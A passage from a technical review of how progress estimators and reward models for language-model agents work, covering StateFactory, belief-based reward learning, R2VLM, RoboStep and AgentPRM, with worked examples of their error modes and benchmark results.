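In ScienceWorld, things change on their own. If an agent puts a pot of cold water on a lit stove and goes to another room, the water heats up, but StateFactory's record still lists it as cold. If the agent takes ice out of a freezer and leaves it on a table, the record still lists it as frozen after it melts. The progress estimate will be too low in the first case and too high in the second until the agent looks again. The record doesn't store how old a fact is or how likely it is to have changed.

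Information that the model leaves out is also hard to recover. The filtering prompt instructs the model to exclude any fact whose relevance is uncertain, so the model might drop a small key from the record if the agent passes it long before finding the locked box it opens. Later steps cannot access the reply that mentioned the key, whereas a judge that rereads the log could still find it.

The model can also make a different kind of mistake, which is to copy facts from the goal record into the state record. The extraction prompt includes the goal record so that the model can identify which objects matter. If the model copies "The potato is hot" into the state record at step 0, the formula compares the goal with a copy of itself and returns a similarity of 1. In the worked example, the estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.85, while the true progress is 0.17.

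This mistake persists because the copied fact becomes part of the previous state at the next step, and the model is supposed to carry facts forward from that state. A reply that contradicted the fact could still lead the model to correct it, but AlfWorld's replies usually do not mention an object's temperature until the agent heats or cools it.

In their prompt, Shen and colleagues call the goal record "a forbidden source", require a supporting phrase from the latest reply for each fact, and tell the model to reject anything that appears only in the goal. A corresponding rule keeps facts that merely happen to be true now out of the goal record. Without it, the potato's position on countertop 3 might become part of the goal, and the estimate would fall when the agent picked the potato up.

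The paper does not report how often the safeguards fail. Copying might explain part of Qwen3-14B's poor result, because an estimator that rates the goal as already met in both the expert's attempt and the random one gives them the same score. Checking the records against the simulators' own states would show whether it does, and how many of the stored facts are out of date.

### Choosing actions with the estimate

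Shen and colleagues also used StateFactory to help an agent choose its commands. The baseline was ReAct, a common method in which a language model writes a short thought before each action. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33 | 55.97 |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00 | 93.00 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63 | 35.03 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks in AlfWorld and 100 in BlocksWorld. If those were the test sizes, the new agent solved 29 more tasks in AlfWorld, which is far too many to be chance, and eight more in BlocksWorld, which could more easily be chance.

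At each step, a separate prompt narrows the valid commands to three, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory predicts the state each command would lead to and scores the command by the expected rise in the progress estimate, minus a penalty for repetition. The agent then makes the final choice with these scores in its prompt. Shen and colleagues give no details of how StateFactory predicts the result of a command before the agent issues it.

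The new agent therefore differs from plain ReAct in at least three ways: it has a command filter, a repetition penalty and the progress estimates. Any of them could have produced the gains. Language-model agents often get stuck in loops, which both the penalty and the filter directly counteract.

The filter prompts also contain advice that the baseline prompts lack. In AlfWorld, the model is told to avoid loops and commands that had no effect before. In ScienceWorld, it is warned that focusing on the wrong object loses 100 points. In BlocksWorld, it is told to free blocked blocks first, a step the progress estimate does not reward. In the tower example, unstacking the red block would lower the estimate by about 0.15, so a good agent would have to ignore the score. The higher success rate in BlocksWorld may be due more to the filter than to StateFactory.

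Shen and colleagues did not test an agent with the filter and the penalty but no progress estimates, which would have shown how much the estimates add. They also did not test replacing StateFactory with a language-model judge, which would have been useful because the judge was more accurate than StateFactory in BlocksWorld and less accurate in the other two environments. If accuracy on the benchmark carries over to planning, the judge should have helped more than StateFactory in BlocksWorld and less in the other two.

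They also combined StateFactory with a tree search, in which a second language model, the world model, predicts the reply to each command and StateFactory scores the predicted result. They report one example of this and no success rate. In the example, the agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp, which it did in 13 commands. An agent that knew where the CD and the lamp were could have done it in four.

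The scores in this example only partly follow the agent's progress. Finding the CD raised the estimate by 0.29, and switching on the lamp raised it by 0.22. Walking back to the desk where the CD lay raised it by 0.31, but picking up the CD raised it by only 0.12. Between those two commands, the agent spent three steps on what is labeled in the paper as redundant exploration.

The prompt printed for the world model also lists facts that the agent could not have observed, including a credit card inside a closed drawer, so the search can predict what the agent will find before it looks. The example therefore does not show how StateFactory would guide a search under partial observability, where the world model would have to predict the drawer's contents without being given them.

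## Reward models with a learned memory, and the cost of a wrong belief

StateFactory's memory is a written record in a format its designers chose, but an estimator can also learn from examples what to remember. Neither kind of memory adds information to the history. The main practical benefit of both is that the model has less text to process.

### The cost of rereading

If an attempt has 50 steps and each command and its reply take up 200 tokens, a stateless estimator reads 200 tokens after the first step, 400 after the second and 10,000 after the last, for a total of 255,000. A stateful estimator that carries a 300-token summary reads 500 tokens at every step, or 25,000 in all. The totals are equal at four steps, and beyond that the gap grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

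These figures exclude the instructions in the prompt and any repeated calls within a step, and StateFactory makes several. They also exclude output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. Writing a new 300-token summary at every step adds 15,000 output tokens.

Caching can greatly reduce the computation needed to reread the log. Because the log only grows at its end, the software can store its computations for the earlier text and process just the 200 new tokens each time, or 10,000 over the whole attempt. Each new token still requires computation over the stored log, so long attempts remain slower than short ones. An estimator with a cache is still stateless, because the cache stores computations on the log, not earlier estimates.

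### Errors that stay in the record

Reading a summary instead of the full log means reading less, but a mistake in the summary can persist. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of corrupting an important fact, and no later reply mentions that fact. After 50 updates, the chance that the summary is wrong is about 40%. Averaged over all 50 steps, it is wrong 22% of the time. Rereading the full log would be more accurate if the model misread the fact there less than 22% of the time.

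*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) gives an example of such a mistake. Two agents, Alice and Bob, are searching a simulated house. Alice messages Bob about continuing to explore the office and carrying objects to the bed. The language model that tracks the agents' beliefs then records that Alice thinks the bed is in the office, although her message gives no location for the bed.

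Summaries also tend to lose uncertainty. According to *LProp* (2026), a short note such as a confidence score omits the alternatives that an agent would need in order to revise its judgment later, while a detailed note takes more work to read.

Rereading may not solve these problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares language models' belief updates with those Bayes' rule requires, in games where the models must infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy. The updates followed Bayes' rule less closely as the games went on, even though the study defines each belief in terms of the whole history so far. In early rounds, the models' stated beliefs also followed Bayes' rule less closely than the beliefs researchers recovered from the models' internal activity. A written belief state may therefore be less accurate than the information inside the model that wrote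 it.

### Learning what to remember

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained reward models with a memory before language-model agents were common. Most reward models at the time scored each step separately and added up the scores. Early and colleagues added a hidden state, *h*, which changes as the attempt proceeds:

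total reward = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here *s* is only the visible part of the situation, and δ is the rule that updates the memory. The model learns R, δ and the starting value of *h* together. Its only training labels are the total rewards of each trajectory, and training minimises the squared error of the predicted totals.

The researchers built five tasks in which the same observation can have different rewards. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and observes only its position.

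| Task | Reward | What the observation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | the treasure zone costs a point per step until step 50, then earns one | the time |
| Moving | the treasure zone earns a point per step but slides left and right | where the zone is |
| Key | the treasure zone earns points only after a visit to the key zone | whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | the treasure zone earns more after a longer stay in the charging zone | the charge |
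| Lunar Lander | a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover | how long it has spent on the pad |

The Key task shows how a model can learn about individual steps from only the total score of each attempt. An attempt with ten steps in the treasure zone earns 10 points if the agent visited the key zone first and 0 if it did not. A reward based only on the current position cannot explain both totals, so the model has to remember whether the agent visited the key zone.

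Early and colleagues compared four models. Three use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent neural network that updates a list of numbers at each step. They limited this list to two numbers, which they knew were enough for these tasks. The table gives the mean squared errors on Key, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | How it scores a step | Error on totals | Error on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
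| Instance Space NN | from the current position and action, with no memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | as the change in a predicted total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance Space LSTM | from the memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| CSC Instance Space LSTM | from the memory and the current position and action | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The typical error on a total (the square root of the figure in the table) falls from about 2.8 points without memory to 0.6 with the best step-scoring model. Errors on single steps are small for every model, probably because most steps are outside the treasure zone and earn nothing.

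The Embedding Space LSTM has the lowest error on totals but is hardly better than the model without memory on individual steps. It is trained only to predict the total. A progress estimator that accurately predicts the final result may therefore still give inaccurate estimates along the way.

A simpler test, Dial, shows a larger effect on individual steps. Each step has two numbers. The first turns a hidden dial up or down, and the reward is the second number multiplied by the dial's current value. The model without memory had an error of 0.954 per step, compared with 0.022 for the CSC model.

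Early and colleagues also used the models to train agents. The reward model supplied the reward at each step and added its hidden state to the agent's observation, so the agent could see, for example, that it had already collected the key. Agents trained with the CSC model came closest overall to agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, they were the only agents trained on learned rewards that reliably learned to hover. The researchers suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for an agent to use than the true one, and that some errors in the reward may even have helped.

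The method tolerated a good deal of label noise. The researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels between trajectories before the CSC model did as badly as the memoryless model with clean labels, except on single-step error in Timer. However, a program with the correct reward function produced all the labels. The researchers did not test human ratings, which would be rarer and less precise.

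These tasks are also easier than most text environments in one respect. The hidden state depends only on what the model has already seen, so a good enough memory removes all doubt about it, and it doesn't affect what the agent observes next. In a text game, by contrast, the history may not reveal whether a drawer contains a knife, and whether it does affects what happens when the agent opens it.

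Later text-based reward models such as AgentRM process the whole history with a language model and have no separate memory. In theoretical work, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyzes environments that are partly hidden. It also discusses a 2024 framework by Kausik and colleagues in which the environment is visible but a person's feedback depends on a hidden internal state.

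### Averaging over a belief

When the history does not settle what the world state is, an estimator can average over the possibilities. Zolnouri and Cayci define the reward of a belief *b* as

r(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · r(s, a)

which multiplies the reward in each possible state by that state's probability and adds up the results. The same formula works for progress.

Suppose the agent in the potato task shares the kitchen with another cook, who may already have heated the potato. The agent is standing at the dining table with the potato in its hand, and its belief state gives a 70% chance that the potato is hot. If it is hot, one of the route's six commands remains and progress is 0.83. If it is cold, the agent has to walk to the microwave, heat the potato, walk back and put it down. Four commands remain, so progress is 0.33. The expected progress is

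0.7 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.68

An estimator that considers only the likeliest state returns 0.83. StateFactory would do the same if its record listed the potato as hot.

When the agent examines the potato, progress turns out to be either 0.83 or 0.33, with a probability-weighted average of 0.68. The expected progress was therefore right on average before the agent looked, while the estimate of 0.83 was too high by an average of 0.15.

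Expected progress has a lower average squared error than the estimate from the most likely state (0.053 versus 0.075) but a higher average absolute error (0.21 versus 0.15). It also doesn't show why a value is intermediate. A supervisor who sees 0.68 can't tell whether the potato may be cold or whether the agent has just heated it (a state labeled 0.67) and still has to carry it to the table.

### How belief error reaches the reward

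The average can be wrong if the probabilities in it are wrong. If the history supports a 90% chance that the potato is hot, the expected progress should be 0.78, so the estimate of 0.68 is too low by 0.10. Zolnouri and Cayci measure belief error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here it is 0.2. If progress runs from 0 to 1, a belief error of 0.2 can change the expected progress by at most 0.2.

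Their analysis covers a learner that never sees the true state and has an imperfect model of the environment. This model gives the probability of each next state and of each observation. The learner uses it to compute a belief after every step, averages the features of the possible states, and fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The fit uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as the pairwise reward models trained on RewardPrediction. An error in the environment model leads to wrong beliefs, which distort the features the learner uses to infer the reward.

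The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The numbers of states, actions and observations are finite, and the probabilities follow a specified formula that never makes any of them exactly 0.
- The learned model is already close to the true one.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- People's choices follow the expected reward under the correct beliefs. A person who could see inside the closed drawers might choose differently.
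- The environment and its observations are random enough for old errors to fade.

The last assumption determines whether a wrong belief persists. At each step, the imperfect model adds a new error of at most *c* to the belief on average, while part of the old error remains. The expected belief error after *t* steps is at most

c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

The number κ_P measures the worst-case overlap between the possible next states when an agent takes the same action from two different states. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if some pair of states never leads to the same next state. Similarly, κ_Φ measures the overlap between observations. If α is below 1, the total error levels off. In an example with four states, α is 0.88, so the error never exceeds about eight times *c*, however long the attempt lasts.

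AlfWorld does not meet this condition. Walking to another room doesn't change whether a potato is hot or cold, so the two situations never lead to the same next state. κ_P is therefore 0, α is at least 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. A single "examine" command can still correct the belief about the potato, but if the agent never issues that command, nothing in the environment will make the error fade.

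Even a clear observation cannot correct a belief that gives the true state a probability of 0. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's old probability by the probability of the observation in that state, so a probability of 0 stays at 0. Assuming that no probability is exactly 0 avoids this problem. A written record is easier to correct, because a language model can replace "hot" with "cold".

The main theorem bounds the error in the learned reward by the sum of three terms. The first comes from having a limited number of human comparisons and halves when that number quadruples. The second comes from wrong beliefs, and the third from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable. With the recommended setting, the last two together shrink roughly with the square root of the belief error. Collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce them, so someone who already has plenty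 may gain more from improving the model of the environment.

Zolnouri and Cayci found results consistent with this in a simulation with 20 states and attempts of ten steps. They used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons and set the belief error at levels from 0.05 to 0.30. The error in the learned reward fell as they added comparisons, and for a given number of comparisons it was generally larger when the belief error was larger. They set the belief errors directly, so the simulation did not test whether a real learner would make similar errors.

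The bound is far too loose to predict the size of an error in a long attempt, because one factor in it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the simulation's settings, this factor is about 10 for ten steps but would be about 22,000 for 50. Language models also do not compute beliefs by this formula, so the theorem can only suggest where their errors might come from.

### R2VLM: written notes between video clips

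Two recent estimators work from images and keep a memory. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, March 2026) presents R2VLM, a seven-billion-parameter model that processes video of a task in clips of two or four seconds. After each clip, it takes its previous notes and four new images as input, then writes updated notes and a progress estimate from 0 to 100. The notes break the task into steps and list which are complete. The model can also revise the steps, and in one example it adds a washing step after the images show someone washing spinach.

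R2VLM's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points out of 100 on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. An earlier method that received the full video and the same training data was off by 6.2 points, and GPT-5, with no special training, was off by 18.4. But on Ego4D, which contains real first-person videos, R2VLM was off by 19.3 points.

The researchers also trained a version of R2VLM that received the full video instead of notes. On Ego4D, as the videos got longer, its accuracy fell further behind R2VLM's and its response time grew almost in proportion to their length, while R2VLM's response time stayed constant.

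Part of the training rewarded R2VLM for making a smaller error than it had made after the previous clip, which encouraged it to correct its notes. Without this reward, the average error on ALFRED rose from 2.19 to 2.42. The tests provide less evidence about errors that persist for a long time, because the training attempts averaged only about ten updates. The videos show successful demonstrations. To create harder cases, the researchers paired some videos with a different goal that shares only the first few steps, so true progress stops partway. True progress never falls in any of the videos, so these results do not show whether R2VLM would detect an agent undoing its work.

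### RoboStep: a stored step number

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, November 2026) uses a much smaller memory to train robots. A language model first divides a task into steps and writes a reward function for each. RoboStep then stores the number of the current step, and a second model uses camera images to classify that step as complete or incomplete. If it classifies the step as complete, RoboStep increases the stored number by one and switches to the next reward function.

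The researchers added errors to these decisions in a set of simulated tasks. With no errors, robots succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when the checker wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps.

The difference comes from the memory. A completed step that the checker rejects is still complete at the next check, and if errors are independent, the chance of three wrong rejections in a row is 2.7%. An incomplete step can be wrongly accepted at any check, and the chance of this happening within three checks is 66%. Once it happens, the robot gets a reward for the wrong step. Frequent checking can therefore lower the success rate. On one set of tasks, the rate was 12.7% with checks every 16 steps and 31.4% with checks every 128 steps.

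RoboStep can also lower the stored step number. In another test, the researchers disturbed a robot's work after it had completed some steps. Robots recovered in 1.5% of cases when the step number could only go up, and in 76.0% when the checker could compare images and choose an earlier step. Robots given the correct step number recovered in 76.5%.

### From images to text

The basic designs would work with text. A language model can update written notes after each reply as easily as after each clip, and a stored step number does not depend on the type of observation. Wrong acceptances should still do the greater harm, because that harm comes from how the memory works. This is a concern because the language-model judges tested on AgentProcessBench tended to approve neutral and wrong steps.

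The savings in computation would probably be smaller for text. Images use many tokens, and several of the models compared with R2VLM could process only a selection of frames from each video. A text log of 50 steps at 200 tokens each is only 10,000 tokens, which current language models can read in full. R2VLM's advantage over full video is therefore weak evidence that notes would be more accurate than a complete text log.

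A wrong memory is likely to be harder to correct in text than with camera images. A camera image can show that a cube has fallen out of a robot's hand without a separate check. In AlfWorld, the agent has to use a command to check what it is holding, and an agent that relies on the mistaken estimate may not check.

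## AgentPRM: progress as a change in the chance of success

Even a perfectly accurate record of the world state is not enough to predict whether the agent will finish its task, because that also depends on what the agent does next. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, November 2025) proposed judging each step by two quantities. *Promise* is how likely the agent is to succeed after the step, and *progress* is how much the step changed that likelihood.

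AgentPRM gives the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a web page but is not logged in. The agent must leave the page, log in and come back. Opening the log-in page takes it away from the comment box, so a measure of closeness may fall, even though the agent is now more likely to succeed.

AgentPRM is a stateless language model that reads the goal and the history at each step and returns one number. It is a different system from AgentRM, the reward model by Xia and colleagues.

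### Q, V and advantage

The definitions come from reinforcement learning. Here sₜ is the history before action aₜ, including the latest reply, and π is the agent's policy.

- **Q(sₜ, aₜ)** is the average final reward if the agent takes action aₜ and then follows π to the end. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the success probability after the action.
- **V(sₜ)** is the average of Q over the actions that π might choose at that point.
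- **A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)** is the advantage, or how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice.

Promise is Q and progress is A. Computing A seems to require a second model for V, but Xi and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions. The first is that the environment gives no reward before the end, so the previous action earned nothing by itself. The second is that transitions are deterministic, so the previous action could have led only to the present situation. The value of having taken that action is then the value of being where the agent is now, Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = V(sₜ), provided that later rewards are not discounted. Substituting this into the definition gives

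A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Progress is therefore the difference between two successive estimates of promise.

The second assumption can fail under partial observability. Even if a simulated kitchen is deterministic, an estimator that reads only the history cannot predict what a closed cupboard contains. Suppose a potato is equally likely to be in either of two cupboards and the agent has time to open only one. Opening the left one has a Q of 0.5. If the potato is there, taking it has a Q of 1, so the formula counts "take potato" as a large step forward of 0.5. By the original definition, the advantage of that action is 0, since any sensible agent would take a potato it can see. The gain of 0.5 came from opening the right cupboard by luck, but the formula credits it to the next action.

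The definition also differs from the everyday meaning of progress. Because V is the average of Q over the policy's actions, the advantages of those actions average to zero. An agent that is certain to choose the right action at every step therefore makes no progress in this sense.

### What the second loss term adds

Xi and colleagues train the model, M, on labels Q̂ with a loss in two parts:

L = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β · ½[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

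The first part fits promise and the second fits progress. They set β to 1, which gives the parts equal weight.

A model that fits promise perfectly also fits progress perfectly, so the second part adds no information, but it changes how heavily training penalizes different errors. If M is too high by 0.1 at every step, the second part is 0. If M is too high by 0.1 at one step and too low by 0.1 at the next, the first part is still 0.005 per step, but the second part adds 0.02. When an agent only has to rank its options within one task, a constant error is harmless, but an error that varies between steps can reverse the ranking.

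The log-in example does not quite show why this term is necessary. For an agent that knows how to log in, opening the log-in page already has a higher Q than staying put, so an accurate estimate of promise would favour it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning, makes a clearer case for progress. It describes a search that must choose between two partial solutions. The latest step lowered the chance of success by 0.05 in the first and raised it by 0.20 in the second. If the resulting chances are, say, 0.55 and 0.50, a search that ranks by promise alone keeps the first and discards the second, which is the one that is improving.

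Setlur and colleagues therefore add a multiple of progress to promise when they rank partial solutions. AgentPRM's search instead ranks partial attempts by M alone, so progress affects how the model is trained but is not considered separately when the agent chooses.

### Two ways to label a step

Nobody can observe a success probability directly, so the labels must come from sampled attempts. One method, similar to AgentRM's tree search, has the agent continue many times from each step of a recorded attempt. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats success probability as a hidden quantity that a finite number of such continuations can only estimate. With 16 continuations and a true chance of 0.5, the typical error is 0.125, and the error in the difference between two steps is about 0.18, so small amounts of progress are hard to distinguish from noise.

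In their comparison, Xi and colleagues follow earlier practice in using a cruder label, which is 1 if any of the 16 continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of success is *p*, this label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This probability is 0.56 when *p* is 0.05 and 0.97 when *p* is 0.2, so the label barely distinguishes a poor position from an excellent one.

The second method, temporal-difference learning, needs only complete attempts. It builds the label for a step partly from the model's own estimates at later steps and partly from the final result. The basic quantity is the change from one estimate to the next:

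δₜ = rₜ + γMₜ − Mₜ₋₁

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the present and later changes, giving less weight to those further ahead:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The label is Q̂ₜ = Âₜ + Mₜ₋₁, except at the last step, where it is the actual result. A λ of 0 would rely entirely on the model's own estimates, and a λ of 1 entirely on the result. Xi and colleagues use 0.95.

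### A three-step attempt

Suppose an agent opens the log-in page, logs in (which returns it to the article) and posts its comment. Before the first step, it would have succeeded in 4 of 16 continuations. The numbers are invented, and γ is 1. The printed formula for δ would count success twice at the last step, once as the reward and once in the model's estimate, so this calculation uses only the reward at that step.

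| Step | Action | Successful continuations | Share | Any-success label | M | Temporal-difference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open the log-in page | 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.956 |
| 2 | log in | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.985 |
| 3 | post the comment | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.000 |

For the first step, the temporal-difference label works out as

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.0475 × 0.70 + 0.9025 × 1 = 0.956

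By the share of successful continuations, each action makes progress of 0.25. By the any-success label, none of them makes any progress.

The temporal-difference labels hardly rise either, because this attempt succeeded and the final result largely determines them. The model learns intermediate values only by training on many attempts. If the agent had failed after three steps, with the same estimates along the way, the label for step 1 would have been 0.053. A model trained on equal numbers of these successes and failures minimises its squared error by predicting the correct value, about 0.50.

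Within this single attempt, the progress term moves the estimates closer together. M rises by 0.30 between steps 1 and 2 but the labels rise by only 0.029, and this mismatch of 0.271 adds ½ × 0.271², or 0.037, to the loss.

The final result counts for less in the labels of steps further from the end. It makes up 77% of the first step's label in a six-step WebShop attempt, but only 38% in a 20-step attempt. The rest of the label comes from the model's own estimates, which may be wrong.

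### What the labels cost

For each task, Xi and colleagues sampled either one attempt with 16 continuations per step or 16 complete attempts. The continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens as the complete attempts in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. Agents guided by the model trained on continuations also scored slightly lower, with 70.5 against 76.0 in the largest WebShop search and 88.3 against 89.8 in BabyAI. The any-success rule may explain part of that difference, but the test did not compare it with averaging the continuations' results.

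The ratio should grow with the length of the task. If every continuation takes as many steps as the original attempt had left, a five-step attempt requires about twice as many sampled steps as 16 complete attempts, and a 50-step attempt requires about 25 times as many.

Continuations also require an environment that can return to an earlier point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rejects continuations for robots for this reason. An agent that has sent an email or bought shoes on a live website has the same problem.

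*ProAct* (2026) uses averages over sampled continuations instead of temporal-difference labels because value models trained on long language-agent tasks gave estimates with high variance, which often made training unstable.

### Tests on three tasks

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM in WebShop, BabyAI's grid world and TextCraft, where agents craft items using Minecraft's recipes. They compared it with an outcome model, which predicts only whether a whole attempt succeeds, and with a value-only model, which learns to give every step the final reward of its attempt.

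The table shows results for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B. The beam search kept eight partial attempts and sampled eight next actions for each (8×8). Scores are success rates in percent, except in BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on expert attempts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with the outcome model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
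| Search with the value-only model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

AgentPRM leads in all three environments, though the tests had only 100, 90 and 97 tasks. Its lead over the value-only model is 21.5 points in WebShop, which is too large to be chance. The lead is 12.4 points in TextCraft, which amounts to 12 tasks, and 0.7 points in BabyAI, which means little. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the agent, the WebShop lead was only five points.

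AgentPRM differs from the value-only model in both its labels and its loss, so these scores do not show how much the progress term contributes. When Xi and colleagues removed the term, the Qwen2.5-3B agent did worse with every sampling strategy, though they present the drops only in a chart. The labels probably matter too, since the model trained on continuations reached 70.5 in WebShop, well above the value-only model.

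Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, found less benefit from relative judgments. The paper describes a separate system, also called AgentPRM, that was tested in AlfWorld. One version of its estimator learned to predict success, and another learned to judge which of two actions was better in the same situation. Agents trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but the second version had much less data to learn from because its pairs of actions had to come from situations the agent had visited more than once.

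Xi and colleagues also used their model as a reward for training agents in BabyAI and TextCraft, where it worked better than the other reward models. But each attempt's reward was the model's score at the final step, so this experiment did not test step-by-step progress.

Beam search may not be available outside a simulator. Choudhury points out that a real environment can respond unpredictably, so an agent cannot list its possible futures in advance. The agent can still propose several actions, estimate Q for each and carry out only the best. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) bases this method on the classical result that, if Q is exact, always choosing the action with the highest Q improves on the policy for which Q was computed.

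### An estimate that belongs to one policy

Because the probability of success depends on the agent's policy, an estimate made for one agent can be badly wrong for another. If three commands remain, an agent that gets each one right 98% of the time has a 94% chance of finishing, while an agent that gets each one right 40% of the time has a 6% chance. If training raises the second agent's accuracy to 80%, its chance rises to 51%, but an estimator trained on its early attempts would still return 6%.

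*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of error on mathematics problems. It compared the scores of process reward models, whose input does not identify the language model writing the solution, with the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The scores were generally too high. On the easier of two problem sets, the average gap (expected calibration error) was 0.28 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.10 for the much stronger Qwen-2.5-7B. But on the harder set, two of the stronger models had the largest gaps, so a language model's weakness alone does not explain the errors.

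Such errors matter when the estimate is used as a probability. An agent with a success chance *p* needs about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) independent attempts to succeed at least once with probability C. For C = 0.99, that is seven attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. If *p* is estimated at 0.5 but is really 0.1, seven attempts give only a 52% chance of at least one success.

Park and colleagues found the same effect in practice. With the original scores, their method sampled about one solution per problem out of a possible 64, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the easier problems. After they fine-tuned the reward model on Llama's own continuations, the method used 64% of the possible samples and Llama solved 46.2% of the problems, close to the 47.6% it solved with all 64 samples.

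Some evidence seems to contradict this dependence on the policy. Xia and colleagues found that AgentRM, which learned from a small agent's attempts, helped a much larger agent even more. Setlur and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter model did better when guided by progress measured with a 9-billion-parameter model than by progress measured with itself. In AlfWorld, Choudhury trained an estimator on an agent's first attempts and used it to choose among 16 proposed actions at each step. The estimator raised that agent's success rate only from 64.9% to 67.9%, but after a round of training for the agent, the same estimator raised the agent's rate from 73.9% to 84.3%.

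In all three cases, the estimator only had to rank options. A better agent may succeed more often from every situation while the ranking of situations from best to worst stays much the same. A ranking learned from one policy therefore often holds for others, even though the success probabilities are specific to that policy.

A progress estimate based on one policy is not always useful for another. Setlur and colleagues show that progress measured with a very strong or very weak policy is almost useless. A very strong policy succeeds from nearly any state and a very weak one fails from nearly any state, so hardly any step changes the chance of success. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports that a frozen critic became less useful as the agent it advised improved, although that critic wrote comments instead of giving scores.

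One remedy is to retrain the estimator as the agent changes. Choudhury does this in each of three rounds and keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the estimator's data. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. Another remedy is to put information about the agent's abilities in the estimator's prompt, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) does. It reports that even GPT-5 estimates success inaccurately without this information. *V₀* (2026) similarly infers a policy's current ability from context to make predictions at the start of a task.

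### Dead ends

Closeness to a goal state does not depend on which agent is acting, so it is easier to compare across agents. But it can be high even when success has become impossible. Suppose an agent has to put three eggs on a table and the kitchen contains exactly three. If it places two and breaks the third, an estimator that compares states would return a fairly high number because two thirds of the goal is in place, but the probability of success is 0. The reverse happens with the BlocksWorld tower, where taking the tower apart lowers the closeness estimate but not a competent agent's chance of finishing.

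Sampled continuations can detect a dead end without any rule about eggs, because all of them fail. An estimator trained on the results can learn to recognise similar situations if its training attempts include some. However, it cannot distinguish a task that has become impossible from one that this particular agent is unlikely to complete. An estimate of 0.02 may mean either, but a supervisor would stop the attempt in the first case and hand it to a stronger agent in the second.

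When rewards are graded, Q is an expected score, like AgentRM's values, instead of a success probability, so an action that rules out complete success can have the highest Q. In WebShop, for example, buying shoes in the wrong colour may earn 0.75 and ends the attempt. Continuing to search might give a 60% chance of finding the right shoes, which score 1, and otherwise lead to a purchase worth 0.3. The expected score for searching is then 0.72, so buying the wrong shoes has the higher Q.

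### Success-aware critic learning

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai et al., October 2026) separated these two quantities. Its method, SCALE, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent together with a critic, a model that estimates value during training. The critic has two outputs, one for the expected score and one for the probability of success.

AgentPRM first tested the critic of a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in AlfWorld and WebShop. The test sampled several actions from the same point in an attempt, continued from each one several times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as their results. The critic was less accurate the further a decision was from the end of the task, and close to random guessing for the earliest decisions. An estimator can therefore predict scores reasonably well overall but fail to tell which of two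 early actions is better.

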